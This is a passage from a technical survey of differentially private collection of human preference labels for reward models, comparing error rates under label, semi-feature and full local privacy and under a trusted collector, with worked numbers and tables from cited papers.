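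Real rewards could also be smoother than the main theorems assume. Both neural-network papers allow β to exceed 1, which means that the reward's derivatives are also smooth. With d = 20, an error of 0.01 takes about 10⁷ labels under the non-private formula if β = 4, compared with 10²² if β = 1. Zhao and colleagues' theorems don't cover β above 1, and simple averages of nearby labels can't take advantage of the extra smoothness. A method that can, such as fitting a polynomial to the corrected labels around each item, should keep the same exponent under label LDP, because the corrected labels behave like ordinary noisy data.

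Real preferences seem to have some such structure. InstructGPT's reward model learned something useful from about 33,000 prompts, which would be impossible if preferences varied freely along thousands of dimensions with β = 1. We can't tell from this result whether the structure is extra smoothness, a few relevant directions or an approximately linear reward, and a developer would need a different number of protected labels in each case.

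## Prompts that are only partly public

Many prompts are only partly sensitive, so they fit neither full LDP, which hides the whole item, nor label LDP, which hides none of it. For example, someone might ask a chatbot for a letter to their employer requesting shorter hours because they have multiple sclerosis. Only the diagnosis is sensitive. A developer that could see everything else should need fewer raters than under full LDP, but more than under label LDP.

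Ma, Jia and Yang (2025) worked out how many more in *Locally Private Estimation with Public Features*. They define semi-feature LDP, which divides the d coordinates of an item into public and private ones. The likelihood-ratio bound must hold for any two raters whose items agree on the public coordinates, however much their private coordinates and labels differ. Let s now be the number of private coordinates. Setting s = 0 gives label LDP, and s = d gives full LDP.

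### Each hidden coordinate counts twice

Divide the unit cube into cells of side h again. A rater's public coordinates narrow the possible cells down to a column of h^(−s) cells, and the rater's device has to report only on those. If the items spread evenly, about n·h^(d−s) raters share a column. Within it, the problem is the same as under full LDP, where the variance is of order (number of cells)²/(number of raters · ε²). Here that is

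h^(−2s)/(n·h^(d−s)·ε²) = 1/(nε²h^(d+s)).

Balancing this against the squared bias h^(2β) gives

mean squared error ≈ (nε²)^(−2β/(2β+d+s)).

Each public coordinate adds 1 to the denominator of the exponent and each private coordinate adds 2.

No mechanism can achieve a better exponent. Take two candidates for η that differ in one bump of height about h^β. A rater's public coordinates fall in the bump's column with probability of about h^(d−s). Within that column, the private coordinates land in the right cell with probability of about h^s, so the total variation distance is of order h^(s+β). The privacy inequality of Duchi and colleagues squares this distance, but not the chance of being in the column, which the collector can see. The divergence of n reports is therefore at most of order

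n(e^ε − 1)² · h^(2β+d+s),

which leads to the same exponent as the upper bound.

In the worked example with β = 1, d = 4 and ε = 1, each additional hidden coordinate multiplies the number of labels needed for an error of 0.01 by ten. This factor is 1/h, the number of intervals the collector must divide that coordinate into. The table again sets every constant to 1.

| Private coordinates | Exponent | Labels needed for an error of 0.01 | Error with a million labels |
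|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 10⁶ | 0.010 |
| 1 | 2/7 | 10⁷ | 0.019 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 10⁸ | 0.032 |
| 3 | 2/9 | 10⁹ | 0.046 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 10¹⁰ | 0.063 |

### A histogram combined with a tree

Ma, Jia and Yang's estimator, HistOfTree, cuts each private coordinate into equal intervals, because the collector can't see where the items lie. It divides the public coordinates with a decision tree, which repeatedly cuts a cell in half along one of its longest edges. If several edges tie for longest, it chooses the cut that leaves the least variation in the noisy labels within each half.

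Each rater first sends the public coordinates and a label with Laplace noise. Once the collector has grown the tree, the rater's device sends one randomized bit for each private cell. The label and the set of bits each use half of the privacy budget. To estimate η in a cell, the collector takes the raters in the matching part of the tree, multiplies each noisy label by the corrected bit for that cell, adds up the products, and divides by the sum of the corrected bits.

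Protecting the label and the bits separately adds a lot of noise when ε is small. The estimator multiplies a noisy label by a corrected bit, which at ε = 1 is either 4.5 or −3.5, and the variance of the product grows like 1/ε⁴ as ε shrinks, instead of 1/ε². The published proof leaves out the extra factor of 1/ε² because it treats the corrected bits as lying between −1 and 1. The exponent of n is still right, and a developer can avoid the extra factor by using the earlier partition estimator within each column, which protects cell and label together.

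Amorino and Gloter (2025), in *Minimax rate for multivariate data under componentwise local differential privacy constraints*, found a similar penalty when estimating a probability density. If each of a person's d components goes through its own randomizer with budget ε, then ε^(2d) replaces ε² in the rate. For two components with a budget of 0.1 each, n people count as n/10,000. With one joint randomizer and the same total budget of 0.2, they would count as n/25. Sometimes separate randomizers are unavoidable. In one of the paper's examples, a health insurer and a tax office hold different facts about the same people, and neither will show its data to the other. A hospital that knew the diagnosis and a chatbot company that knew the preference label would be in the same position.

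### Tests on simulated and real data

Ma, Jia and Yang simulated 10,000 people with five coordinates each, three of which affected the label. The error fell steadily as they made more coordinates public. With two private coordinates and ε = 4, the best setting split each private coordinate into only two intervals, so the model learned little more than whether it was high or low.

They also used ten real datasets, with between 74 and about 4,900 records, and treated a few features of each as private. The table gives errors for six of these datasets at ε = 2, as multiples of the error of a decision tree trained without privacy.

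| Dataset | Features | HistOfTree | Private features left out | Everything hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 8 | 1.65 | 1.63 | 1.98 |
| Red wine | 11 | 1.37 | 1.45 | 1.55 |
| Stock portfolios | 12 | 3.04 | 3.32 | 4.23 |
| Pyrimidines | 27 | 1.48 | 1.65 | about 3,000 |
| Origin of music | 68 | 1.13 | 1.26 | about 200,000 |
| Residential buildings | 103 | 1.27 | 1.51 | about 10,000 |

The enormous errors in the last column reflect a poor method more than the accuracy lost to full LDP, since predicting the average label would do far better. It is more informative to compare HistOfTree with leaving out the private features. At ε = 2 HistOfTree usually did a little better, and at ε = 1 its lead was often large. On the building data, for example, its error was 1.59, compared with 3.18 when the private features were left out.

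But it isn't clear that the hidden features produced this lead. The settings that Ma, Jia and Yang tried for HistOfTree included a single interval per private coordinate, which amounts to ignoring that coordinate. They also chose the best setting for each method in hindsight, which a developer couldn't do. None of the data concerned preferences between AI responses, and they ranked the features' sensitivity by their own judgment. They tried to survey people about what they would want to hide, but the answers were too noisy to use.

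### Hiding one detail of a prompt

The theory assumes that the sensitive detail has its own coordinates, but in a language model's embedding it doesn't. Changing "multiple sclerosis" to "a bad back" would shift most of the coordinates, so all of them would count as private. The rater's device would first have to replace the diagnosis with a placeholder, embed the remaining text as public coordinates, and describe the diagnosis with separate private ones.

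Removing the diagnosis from the prompt alone would not keep it private, because responses tend to repeat the prompt. Both draft letters to the employer would probably name the disease, so it would have to be removed from them too.

If both letters only repeat the diagnosis, one private coordinate can cover the prompt and both letters. But one letter might describe the symptoms at length while the other mentions only "a medical condition". That difference could well decide which letter the rater prefers, and describing it takes more private coordinates. With one coordinate for the prompt and one for each response, s = 3, and the worked case needs 10⁹ labels instead of 10⁶.

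The developer could instead leave the detail out and learn the average preference across diagnoses. With a million labels and the detail occupying one of the four coordinates, keeping it as a private coordinate gives an error of about 0.019. Leaving it out gives about 0.004, plus a permanent error equal to the variance in η that the detail causes. The detail is therefore worth collecting only if it typically changes the preference probability by more than about 0.12. A diagnosis might have an effect that large for medical questions, but probably not for the wording of a letter.

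Ma, Jia and Yang also point out that semi-feature LDP protects a hidden detail only if the public part doesn't reveal it. A letter that mentions monthly infusions and trouble walking narrows down the diagnosis even with the name removed.

Raters may also disagree about which details are sensitive. Ma, Jia and Yang let each person choose which to hide, although the choice can itself be revealing. In their estimator, a rater who hides more coordinates adds noise to more cells. If 1 percent of raters hide two extra coordinates and h = 0.1, each of them affects 100 times as many cells as the other raters do, which roughly doubles the total noise. Discarding their reports would improve accuracy if their preferences were typical, but otherwise the model would fail to reflect the preferences of the people who cared most about privacy.

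### Choosing privately from a public pool

Suppose the developer publishes a pool of prompts but doesn't know which one each rater judged. Györfi and Kroll's lower bound for full LDP still applies, because it holds even if the collector knows that the items are uniformly distributed. They add that the proof adapts easily to any density on the cube that stays above a positive constant. A collector who knows the distribution knows what share of raters saw items in each cell, but not which reports came from those raters, so the exponent remains β/(β+d).

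Suppose each rater draws one prompt at random from a pool of 1,000, where each prompt has a fixed pair of responses. The rater's device can hide which prompt was drawn by using K-ary randomized response. *PCKV* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to a similar problem, in which people privately report which film they saw and how they rated it. At ε = 1, the device would report the true prompt with probability e/(e + 999), or 0.27 percent, so more than 99 percent of the labels filed under any given prompt would concern other prompts.

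Gu and colleagues have the device generate a random rating whenever it reports the wrong film. Budgets of 0.5 for the film and 0.5 for the rating then add up to only 0.72 instead of 1. This allows somewhat less noise at a given total budget, but it can't change the exponent.

The collector can make better use of the pool by sending each rater a list of 1,000 random signs, one for each prompt. The rater's device codes the label as +1 or −1, multiplies it by the sign for the prompt the rater saw, applies randomized response, and sends the result. To learn about prompt 52, the collector multiplies every report by that rater's sign for prompt 52 and averages the results. Reports about other prompts cancel out on average because their signs are independent. The collector multiplies the average by 1,000 to make up for the small share of raters who saw prompt 52.

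This satisfies full LDP, since the rater sends only one randomized bit. But every rater now adds noise to every prompt's estimate. At ε = 1, when raters split evenly, the developer needs about 117,000 raters to estimate η for each prompt with a standard error of 0.1 if the pairing is public, and 117 million if it is private. The ratio is exactly the number of prompts. Other schemes could improve on this only by a constant factor, by the argument behind Györfi and Kroll's bound.

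If similar prompts get similar answers, the collector can average over groups of prompts, and the ratio falls to the number of groups. The ratio never exceeds the size of the pool, so a small pool limits the penalty for keeping the pairing private. But a reward model must also handle prompts outside the pool. With β = 1 and d = 4, covering the cube closely enough for an error of 0.01 takes about 10⁴ prompts, so the ratio is 10⁴, as in the earlier comparison of full and label LDP.

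Raters could also reveal part of their choice of prompt, such as its topic. If the pool has ten topics with 100 prompts each, revealing only the topic lowers the ratio from 1,000 to 100. A developer that assigns the prompts itself avoids the problem because it can record which rater received which prompt.

### What fully public examples add

A developer may also have some comparisons whose items and true labels are both public, and can use them to decide where to draw the cells. In *Decision Tree for Locally Private Estimation with Public Data*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023) grow a decision tree on the public examples and then ask private raters to report on its cells under full LDP. The tree can avoid splitting on irrelevant coordinates and use wide cells where items are scarce.

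The theorem assumes that each cell's share of the public items is within a constant factor of its share of the private items. The public and private labels may disagree completely. On the order of n^(d/(2β+2d)) public examples are enough, which is about 250 for a million private raters when β = 1 and d = 4. But the error falls no faster than under ordinary full LDP.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues also prove that without public data, their tree's worst-case error doesn't shrink. This is a weakness of their estimator, which doesn't limit its ratios to between 0 and 1.

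Public data can still help in practice. On data about red wine, with 100 public examples, the tree needed 660 private records to match a histogram trained on 1,100. A harder test used Chicago taxi fares, with 24,436 public trips and about 2.15 million private ones that differed in how passengers had paid. A tree trained on the public trips alone had an error of 3.71 on the private ones. Adding the private reports raised the error to 15.74 at ε = 1 and 4.89 at ε = 2, and lowered it to 3.35 only at ε = 4, a budget too large to give much protection.

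That method uses public labels only to shape the cells. Ma and Yang (2023), in *Optimal Locally Private Nonparametric Classification with Public Data*, also average them with the private reports, in order to predict which response the majority prefers. This requires a stronger assumption. The public and private items must have the same distribution, and on every item the public majority must not contradict the private one. The public majority must also be clear enough: if η is the private preference probability and η_pub the public one, then for some constants c and κ,

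|η_pub(x) − 1/2| ≥ c · |η(x) − 1/2|^κ.

A smaller κ means that the public labels carry a stronger signal. Under these conditions, for ε up to 1, m public examples are worth about

m^((2β+2d)/(2κβ+d))/ε²

private ones with hidden items. For β = κ = 1 and d = 4, a thousand public examples are worth about 100,000 private ones at ε = 1 and 10 million at ε = 0.1. If κ = 2, they are worth only about 5,600 at ε = 1. When the private raters' items are public, the rates for label LDP imply that a thousand public examples with κ = 1 are worth only about 1,000/ε² protected labels. Fully public examples are therefore most valuable when the other raters hide their items.

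The collector can also use public examples to learn what range each coordinate covers. Without them, a collector under full LDP would have to guess, and guessing a range twice as wide as necessary in each of four dimensions multiplies the number of raters needed by 256.

The assumption about majorities is the most doubtful one for preference data. Paid annotators might prefer a cautious answer about stopping a drug, while patients who take it prefer a frank one. More public labels would then only make the model more confident in the answer that patients like less. The developer can check for such disagreements on broad groups of prompts, because averages over many reports are precise even when each report is heavily randomized. A disagreement limited to a few rare prompts would be very hard to detect.

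## What public prompts save when the collector is trusted

The collections described above, from InstructGPT to the comparisons inside ordinary chatbots, all gather raters' true answers. The central model could still protect these raters, because the trusted collector adds noise to anything it releases, such as a fitted reward model. Public prompts help far less here than under the local model. Zhao and colleagues prove that the error in estimating η falls at the same rate whether the items are public or hidden.

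The central guarantee covers any two datasets that differ in one record. That record's item and label may both differ if the items are hidden, but only its label may differ if they are public. Hiding the items is therefore the stricter requirement, as in the local model.

### One draw of noise per cell

Suppose the items are public and m of them lie in a given cell. The collector averages the m true labels and adds one draw of Laplace noise. Changing one label moves the average by 1/m, so noise of scale 1/(mε) is enough, and its variance is 2/(m²ε²).

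In the local model, where each rater adds their own noise, publishing the items cuts the number of noise draws per cell from n to m. A trusted collector needs only one draw per cell even when the items are private, so publishing them can't reduce the number.

With cells of side h and evenly spread items, m is about n·h^d, and

mean squared error ≲ h^(2β) + 1/(nh^d) + 1/(n²ε²h^(2d)).

The best h gives

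mean squared error ≈ n^(−2β/(2β+d)) + (εn)^(−2β/(β+d)).

The first term is the error without privacy, and the second is the error that privacy adds. In the worked example with β = 1, d = 4 and a million labels, the first term is 0.01. The second is 0.004 at ε = 1, 0.01 at ε = 0.1 and 0.025 at ε = 0.01. The privacy term is smaller when ε is above n^(−β/(2β+d)), which is also the typical error of the estimate without privacy. So, ignoring constants, a developer who needs to know preference probabilities to within 0.1 can set ε as low as 0.1 before privacy becomes the main source of error.

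### Why hiding the items costs so little

If the items are hidden, replacing one record can move it from one cell to another. This changes both cells' averages and item counts, so the collector can no longer scale the noise to m. Zhao and colleagues therefore never divide by less than n₀, half the smallest number of items they expect in any cell, and add noise of a fixed scale, 6T/(n₀ε), for labels between −T and T. The noise is several times larger than with public items, but the rate is the same.

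Choosing n₀ requires a lower bound on the density of the items, which a developer may not have. For binary labels, a simpler method doesn't need this bound. The collector counts the 0s and the 1s in each cell and adds Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to every count. Replacing a record changes at most two counts, each by 1, so the method satisfies the definition with the items hidden. When raters split evenly, the noise in the estimate has a variance of about 4/(m²ε²), twice as much as with public items.

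This makes little difference in the earlier example with ten cells and a target standard error of 0.05. At ε = 1, a trusted collector needs about 1,075 labels if the items are public and 1,140 if they are hidden, compared with 1,000 without privacy. Under the local model, the collector needed about 4,700 labels with public items and 80,000 with hidden ones.

A better method couldn't make public items more valuable, because the lower bound comes from changing only the labels. Changing one label can multiply the probability of any estimate by at most e^ε, and changing k labels by at most e^(kε). If changing about 0.7/ε labels reverses the majority in a cell, the probability of any estimate changes by at most a factor of two, so the estimate can't reliably show which majority is real. A bump of height h^β affects about n·h^(d+β) labels in its cell. Setting this equal to 1/ε gives h = (εn)^(−1/(β+d)),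 and h^(2β) is the privacy term in the rate. The argument doesn't require the items to be secret, so the bound holds whether they are public or hidden.

Predicting which response most raters prefer follows the same pattern. When the items are public, Zhao and colleagues choose a response for each cell with probability proportional to e^(εv/2), where v is the number of raters who preferred it. When the items are hidden, they use e^(εv/4), as if the privacy budget were half as large. If 60 raters in a cell prefer the first response and 40 the second, the method picks the first with probability 73 percent at ε = 0.1 when the items are public, and 62 percent when they are hidden. At ε = 1, both probabilities are above 99 percent.

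For labels with no upper limit, such as how much a customer spends, the error also falls faster with a trusted collector than under label LDP. If the labels have a bounded second moment, with β = 1 and d = 4, the error falls as n^(−1/3) with a trusted collector, the same exponent as without privacy, compared with n^(−1/4) under label LDP.

### Linear rewards and the number of dimensions

Developers often use a stronger assumption than smoothness, namely that the reward is linear in the embedding, so that only a vector θ of d weights is unknown. Here public items seem at first to save more. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that if only the labels are private, the squared error in θ has a privacy term of at least order

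d/(n²ε²).

They compare this with an earlier lower bound by Cai and colleagues for a related problem in which the features are also private. That bound has d² in place of d, which makes the term 2,048 times as large for an embedding with 2,048 coordinates. Since both terms fall with the square of n, offsetting that factor would take about 45 times as many labels.

Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the smaller term to protecting a single number instead of a whole vector. But comparing two lower bounds doesn't prove that any method achieves the saving. Their method adds one random vector to the training objective and then minimizes the result. Its error exceeds their lower bound by a factor of order d, and they leave open whether a better method or a better bound would close the gap.

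Their appendix gives another reason for doubt, a second lower bound for the case where only labels are private. Its privacy term is d²/(n²ε²). This bound weights errors in θ by their effect on predicted reward differences, which is closer to what a developer cares about. It also requires a privacy guarantee that never fails, whereas the first bound allows a small probability δ of failure. The extra factor of d can therefore appear even when the items are public, so it isn't necessarily caused by hiding them.

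### A method that protects only the labels

*On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (Chen and Tan, 2024) proposes DP-RL-LOW, a method for choosing the best response to each of a fixed set of prompts. It protects only the labels and treats the prompts and responses as public.

For each pair of responses compared, the method computes the share of raters who preferred one response and adds Gaussian noise. It clips the result to the range that bounded rewards allow and converts it to log-odds, which estimate the difference in reward between the two responses. Because rewards are linear, comparisons on one prompt also help estimate rewards on others, so the method combines all the log-odds, weighting them to keep the variance low.

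The noise matters only for pairs with few comparisons. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 1/100,000, its standard deviation is 0.097 for a pair with 100 comparisons, about twice the sampling error when raters split evenly. With 10,000 comparisons it falls to 0.001, a fifth of the sampling error. The noise and the sampling error are equal at about 375 comparisons.

Chen and Tan measure the reward lost by choosing a wrong response. For any given problem, this loss eventually falls exponentially with n, because the method picks a wrong response only when the errors are larger than the gap between the best response and the next. Once n is large enough, the exponent has the same order as without privacy. Their worst-case bound, which doesn't depend on the size of the gaps, is of order

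1/√n + √(log(1/δ))/(εn),

and its privacy term also becomes negligible as n grows.

This result suits a system with a fixed set of responses, such as standard replies to customers. With a language model, raters usually compare each pair of responses only once, and the noise would then have a standard deviation of almost 10 on a quantity between 0 and 1. Chen and Tan give no corresponding result for hidden prompts, so their work can't show how much the public prompts contributed.

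### A method that protects the whole record

Cho and Sun protect the prompt, both responses and the label together. Their method uses the private data only to train the reward model, which learns a linear reward on top of embeddings from a fixed pre-trained language model. Each training step limits how much any one record can contribute and adds Gaussian noise to the total. An unmodified language model then writes several responses to a new prompt, and the private reward model picks the one with the highest score. This second stage uses none of the privacy budget because it doesn't use the private data.

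The alternative is to train the language model itself under differential privacy. Cho and Sun argue that this works less well because a single record can have an arbitrarily large influence on a training step, and limiting that influence distorts the training. A linear reward with embeddings of bounded length limits the influence from the start.

For a fixed limit on how far the system may depart from the original language model, they bound the value lost through errors in the reward by order

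d/n + d/(n²ε²),

up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that no private method can guarantee a loss below order

max{d/n, min(1/(nε), d/(n²ε²))}.

The two bounds agree when n is at least about d/ε. The privacy term is the smaller one once n exceeds 1/ε², which is 100 records at ε = 0.1. By these formulas, privacy adds little error for any realistic dataset, even with the prompts hidden. The two hard cases in the lower bound's proof have the same prompts and responses and differ only in how raters choose, so that bound should also hold when the prompts are public. If so, public prompts again reduce the error by at most a constant factor.

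However, that constant could be large. The upper bound treats the smallest variance of the embedding differences in any direction as fixed. If embeddings have bounded length, this variance is at most of order 1/d, so the error bound grows faster with d than the formula suggests.

Cho and Sun tested the method by training on 32,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and evaluating on another 8,000. The language model was Gemma-2B-IT, and the reward model had 2,049 trainable parameters. The table shows how often each method scored the preferred response higher, which random guessing would do 50 percent of the time.

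| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reward model | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| Reward model and language model both trained privately | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |
| Language model trained privately with DPO | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |

The private reward model's accuracy hardly depends on ε. Cho and Sun suggest that the fixed embeddings limit accuracy more than the noise does. This is plausible, but they don't report the accuracy of the same model trained without privacy, so the experiment can't show how much privacy reduced accuracy.

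The lead over the other two methods is also hard to interpret. Cho and Sun scored those two methods by the total probability that the trained language model assigned to each response, which favors short responses. A language model that had barely changed in training would score about the same as the original model, and they don't report the original's score.

Simulations with seven features give a fairer comparison. With 1,000 records, ε = 1 and a tight limit on departures from the original policy, Cho and Sun's method missed 43 percent of the possible improvement, while private DPO produced a policy far worse than the original. But with only 100 records and a looser limit, private DPO did better.

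### What trust buys

The next table compares the central and local models at the same n and ε, using the earlier example with ten cells and evenly split raters, now with 10,000 labels. It gives the standard error of the estimated preference probability in each of the ten cells.

| | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Trusted collector, public items | 0.016 | 0.021 |
| Trusted collector, hidden items | 0.016 | 0.025 |
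| Local model, public items | 0.034 | 0.32 |
| Local model, hidden items | 0.14 | over 1 |

At ε = 0.1, a trusted collector can still learn a useful amount, even with the items hidden, while a collector in the local model learns almost nothing. For linear rewards, Chowdhury and colleagues find that privacy adds an error of about 1/(εn) in the central model and 1/(ε√n) in the local one, leaving aside the number of dimensions. With 10,000 labels, the added error is a hundred times larger in the local model. In Cho and Sun's experiment, randomized response at ε = 0.5 would have made the 32,000 training labels only about as informative as 1,900 unprotected ones, which is fewer than the number of parameters in the reward model.

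When raters trust the developer, the developer therefore has little statistical reason to leave prompts unprotected. This matters most for people who write their own prompts, such as HH-RLHF's crowdworkers and chatbot users.

But ε doesn't limit what someone with access to the collector's servers can learn. A hacker could copy every rater's true label, a court could order the company to hand the labels over, and an employee could look up how a particular rater answered a question about abortion. In the local model, all three would find only randomized reports. A trusted collector can reduce these risks by deleting the raw labels once it has fitted the reward model, but raters can't check that it did.

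## Linear reward models and the policies trained on them

When raters won't share their true answers, a developer has to learn from randomized reports. Under the smoothness assumption, no realistic number of reports is enough to learn the reward once the embedding has more than a few coordinates. Learning a linear reward, which is a single layer of weights applied to a fixed embedding, takes far fewer reports.

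Chowdhury and colleagues analyze this case under label LDP. Let φ(s, a) be the embedding of prompt s with response a, and let θ be the vector of weights, so that the reward is φ(s, a)·θ. With v = φ(s, a₁) − φ(s, a₀), the Bradley–Terry model becomes

P(y = 1) = σ(v·θ).

Here d is the number of features that describe a prompt and response together. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that every φ(s, a) has length at most L and that θ has length at most B, so any two rewards differ by at most 2LB.

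### Two ways to fit flipped labels

The obvious method is maximum likelihood, in which the developer picks the θ that makes all the reports most likely. If u = v·θ is the predicted reward difference and p is the probability that randomized response sends the true label, a report of 1 has probability σ(u)·p + (1 − σ(u))·(1 − p). Chowdhury and colleagues' error bound for this method holds only if ε > 2LB. Even if rewards never differ by more than 2, a difference at which 88 percent of labels would favor the higher-reward response, ε must exceed 2.

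The restriction comes from the shape of the loss, which is the negative logarithm of a report's probability. Without flipping, the loss of a label of 1 keeps rising as u becomes more negative. With flipping, it levels off at log(1 + e^ε), because the model can always explain the report as a flip. A curve that levels off in this way is not convex, and the proof needs strong convexity, which means that the loss curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere. The curvature for a report of 1 is

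σ′(u) − σ′(u + ε),

where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. This is positive only if u > −ε/2, and a report of 0 likewise requires u < ε/2. At ε = 1 the loss is therefore sure to be convex only where the model predicts a majority of 62 percent or less. Since reward differences can reach 2LB, the argument strictly needs ε > 4LB, twice the threshold in the theorem.

Chowdhury and colleagues avoid the problem with a different loss. For a report of 1 it is

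−p·log σ(u) + (1 − p)·log σ(−u),

and for a report of 0 the two logarithms swap places. Averaged over the random flip, this equals tanh(ε/2) times the ordinary loss for the true label. Apart from that factor, it is what the developer would get by putting the corrected labels from the single-item case (1.58 and −0.58 at ε = 1) into the ordinary loss. Its curvature is tanh(ε/2)·σ′(u) for either report, which is positive at every ε.

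Weng, He and Zhou (2025) showed in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* that the threshold was a limitation of the proof. They first bound the error in the preference probabilities by comparing likelihoods, which doesn't require convexity, and then convert that bound into one on the error in rewards. Plain maximum likelihood has the same dependence on n and ε as the corrected loss, for every ε.

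Their result describes the θ that maximizes the likelihood, however, which is harder to find when the loss isn't convex, because training can stop at a local optimum. The corrected loss has a different weakness. For a report of 1, it falls without limit as u grows, by about 0.27 per unit at ε = 1. This does little harm when a single linear layer is trained on many more reports than it has weights, because conflicting reports keep the weights from growing too large. A large network with all its layers trained could memorize each report and push the loss toward minus infinity. The plain loss can't fall below −log p, so it is probably safer for training a whole network.

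### How much accuracy the flipping costs

Chowdhury and colleagues measure error by the typical (root mean square) mistake in the predicted reward differences of the items that raters judged. Leaving out constants and the confidence level, their bound for the corrected loss is

error ≲ G · (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) · √(d/n), where G = 2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB).

The fraction is 1/tanh(ε/2), so n reports are again worth n·tanh²(ε/2) unprotected labels. The number of dimensions doesn't affect this exchange rate.

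They also prove that under label LDP no method can guarantee a squared error below order

d/n + d/((e^ε − 1)²n).

The proof constructs a set of possible weight vectors that predict clearly different rewards. The size of this set grows exponentially with d, so identifying the right vector requires a total divergence of order d. The privacy inequality of Duchi and colleagues limits each report's contribution to at most (e^ε − 1)² times the squared difference in predicted reward. Since (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) equals 1 + 2/(e^ε − 1), the upper and lower bounds agree for every ε, apart from constants and G.

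The table shows roughly how many labels a developer needs for a typical error of 0.2 in the reward difference, if raters split almost evenly on most items.

| Weights to learn | No privacy | ε = 2 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | 3,400 | 9,400 | 800,000 |
| 2,048 | 200,000 | 350,000 | 960,000 | 82 million |

An error of 0.2 in the reward difference corresponds to an error of about 0.05 in the preference probability. Under the smoothness assumption alone, learning in 20 dimensions required about 10²² labels to reach an error twice as large. Linearity therefore makes label LDP practical with the embeddings developers use, at least for ε around 1. But if the true reward isn't linear in those embeddings, some error will remain no matter how many labels the developer collects.

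The two bounds differ mainly by the factor G. Chowdhury and colleagues put G at about e^(LB), although their formula gives about e^(2LB). G is 9.5 when LB = 1 and 57 when LB = 2, and the number of labels in the upper bound grows with the square of G. They hope a better analysis will give a milder dependence.

A short calculation suggests that privacy rules this out in the worst case. Suppose the reward difference is close to 2LB on every item, so that raters nearly always agree. Changing this difference by a small amount δ then changes the preference probability by only about δ/G. By the privacy inequality, n reports provide a divergence of order n(e^ε − 1)²δ²/G², so no method can estimate the reward difference more precisely than about

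G/((e^ε − 1)√n).

For small ε, this matches the upper bound, including the dependence on G. A developer that uses label LDP should therefore ask raters to compare responses of similar quality.

Chowdhury and colleagues also simulated the methods with 3, 5 and 10 features, 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, and ε of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. As the theory predicts, the local method had the largest error, followed by the trusted-collector method and then the method without privacy. They describe the simulations, which used no real preferences, as a proof of concept. They drew the weights and features from normal distributions, so the features had no upper limit L.

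### Hiding the items in a single round

Chowdhury and colleagues call the problem challenging if raters also hide their items and each sends only one message, and they leave it open. The difficulty is visible in the gradient of the ordinary loss, which a developer follows to improve θ step by step. It is the sum over raters of (σ(v·θ) − y)·v, which splits into two parts:

sum of σ(v·θ)·v − sum of y·v.

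The second sum depends on the labels but not on θ, so one noisy report per rater is enough to estimate it. The first sum changes with θ, but the only data it uses are the items. If the items are public, the collector can compute it without asking raters anything. If they are hidden, the collector has to question raters again at every step or choose questions in advance that cover every θ it might reach.

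Least-squares regression avoids this difficulty because it replaces σ(v·θ) with v·θ. The first sum then becomes θ multiplied by a fixed matrix, which raters can help estimate in a single round. The logistic curve is nearly straight for small reward differences, so a developer could use least squares as an approximation when most comparisons are close.

Each extra round adds delay because the collector has to wait for all the devices to reply before it can write the next question. According to *On PAC Learning Halfspaces in Non-interactive Local Privacy Model* (Su, Xu and Wang, 2022), the systems deployed by Google and Apple all use one round.

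Dagan and Feldman (2019), in *Interaction is Necessary for Distributed Learning with Privacy or Communication Constraints*, proved that a single round can be exponentially worse than several. They consider linear separators, where a hyperplane divides the items labeled 1 from those labeled 0. The margin ρ is the smallest absolute cosine of the angle between an item's vector and the hyperplane's normal vector θ, so ρ = 0.1 means that every item lies at least 5.7 degrees from the hyperplane. A large margin usually makes learning easy.

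Random guessing is wrong on half the items. Dagan and Feldman show that for any r between 0 and 1, a one-round method that guarantees an error rate of 1/2 − ρ^(1−r) or less needs at least

exp(C·ρ^(−2r/5))/e^(2ε)

raters, provided the items have enough coordinates. (C depends only on r.) Even a small improvement on guessing can thus take a number of raters that is exponential in a power of 1/ρ. A still smaller improvement, of order ρ, is possible with few raters, so the theorem leaves little room for a better one-round method.

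In the proof's hard case, the items with label 1 and those with label 0 have nearly the same averages, both for single coordinates and for products of a few coordinates. A hyperplane still separates the two groups almost perfectly, but questions chosen in advance are very unlikely to reveal where it is.

With about 1/ρ² rounds of questions, the collector no longer needs exponentially many raters. The collector can then run a version of the perceptron, a classic algorithm that starts with a guess for θ, finds the items it gets wrong, and adjusts θ. Each question depends on the previous answers, and the number of raters needed is polynomial in 1/ρ, 1/ε and one over the target error rate. For smooth preference probabilities, by contrast, questioning raters in sequence couldn't improve the rate.

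Daniely and Feldman (2018) found in *Locally Private Learning without Interaction Requires Separation* that only the questions about items need several rounds. The collector can fix all the questions about labels in advance, a separation similar to the gradient's split into two sums. If the collector already knows the distribution of the items, it can answer the questions about items itself, and one round is enough.

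Prompts are public in the weakest sense when only their distribution is known. For smooth preference probabilities, knowing the distribution didn't change the exponent, but here it can reduce the number of raters needed from exponential to polynomial. A public sample of unlabeled items also works, so a developer might use published chatbot conversations if they resemble the hidden ones.

| What the collector knows about the items | Rounds | Raters needed for a separator with margin ρ |
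|---|---|---|
| Nothing | One | Exponential in a power of 1/ρ |
| Nothing | About 1/ρ² | Polynomial |
| Their distribution, or an unlabeled public sample | One | Polynomial |
| Which item each rater judged | One | Polynomial |

Polynomial numbers can still be far too large. Su and colleagues worked out that Daniely and Feldman's method with public unlabeled items needs about

d¹⁰/(ε²ρ¹²α⁶)

raters for an error rate of α, and as many public items. With ten dimensions, ρ = α = 0.1 and ε = 1, that is 10²⁸, ignoring constants and logarithms.

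Su and colleagues propose methods whose requirements grow only linearly with d. The methods train a rough classifier on the private reports, use it to label the public items, and then train a second classifier on those items. One method needs on the order of d/α⁴ public items and the other d/α², or 100,000 and 1,000 in the same example. But both rely on assumptions about how the items are distributed, which nobody has checked for language-model embeddings.

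### How far the hardness result applies to preferences

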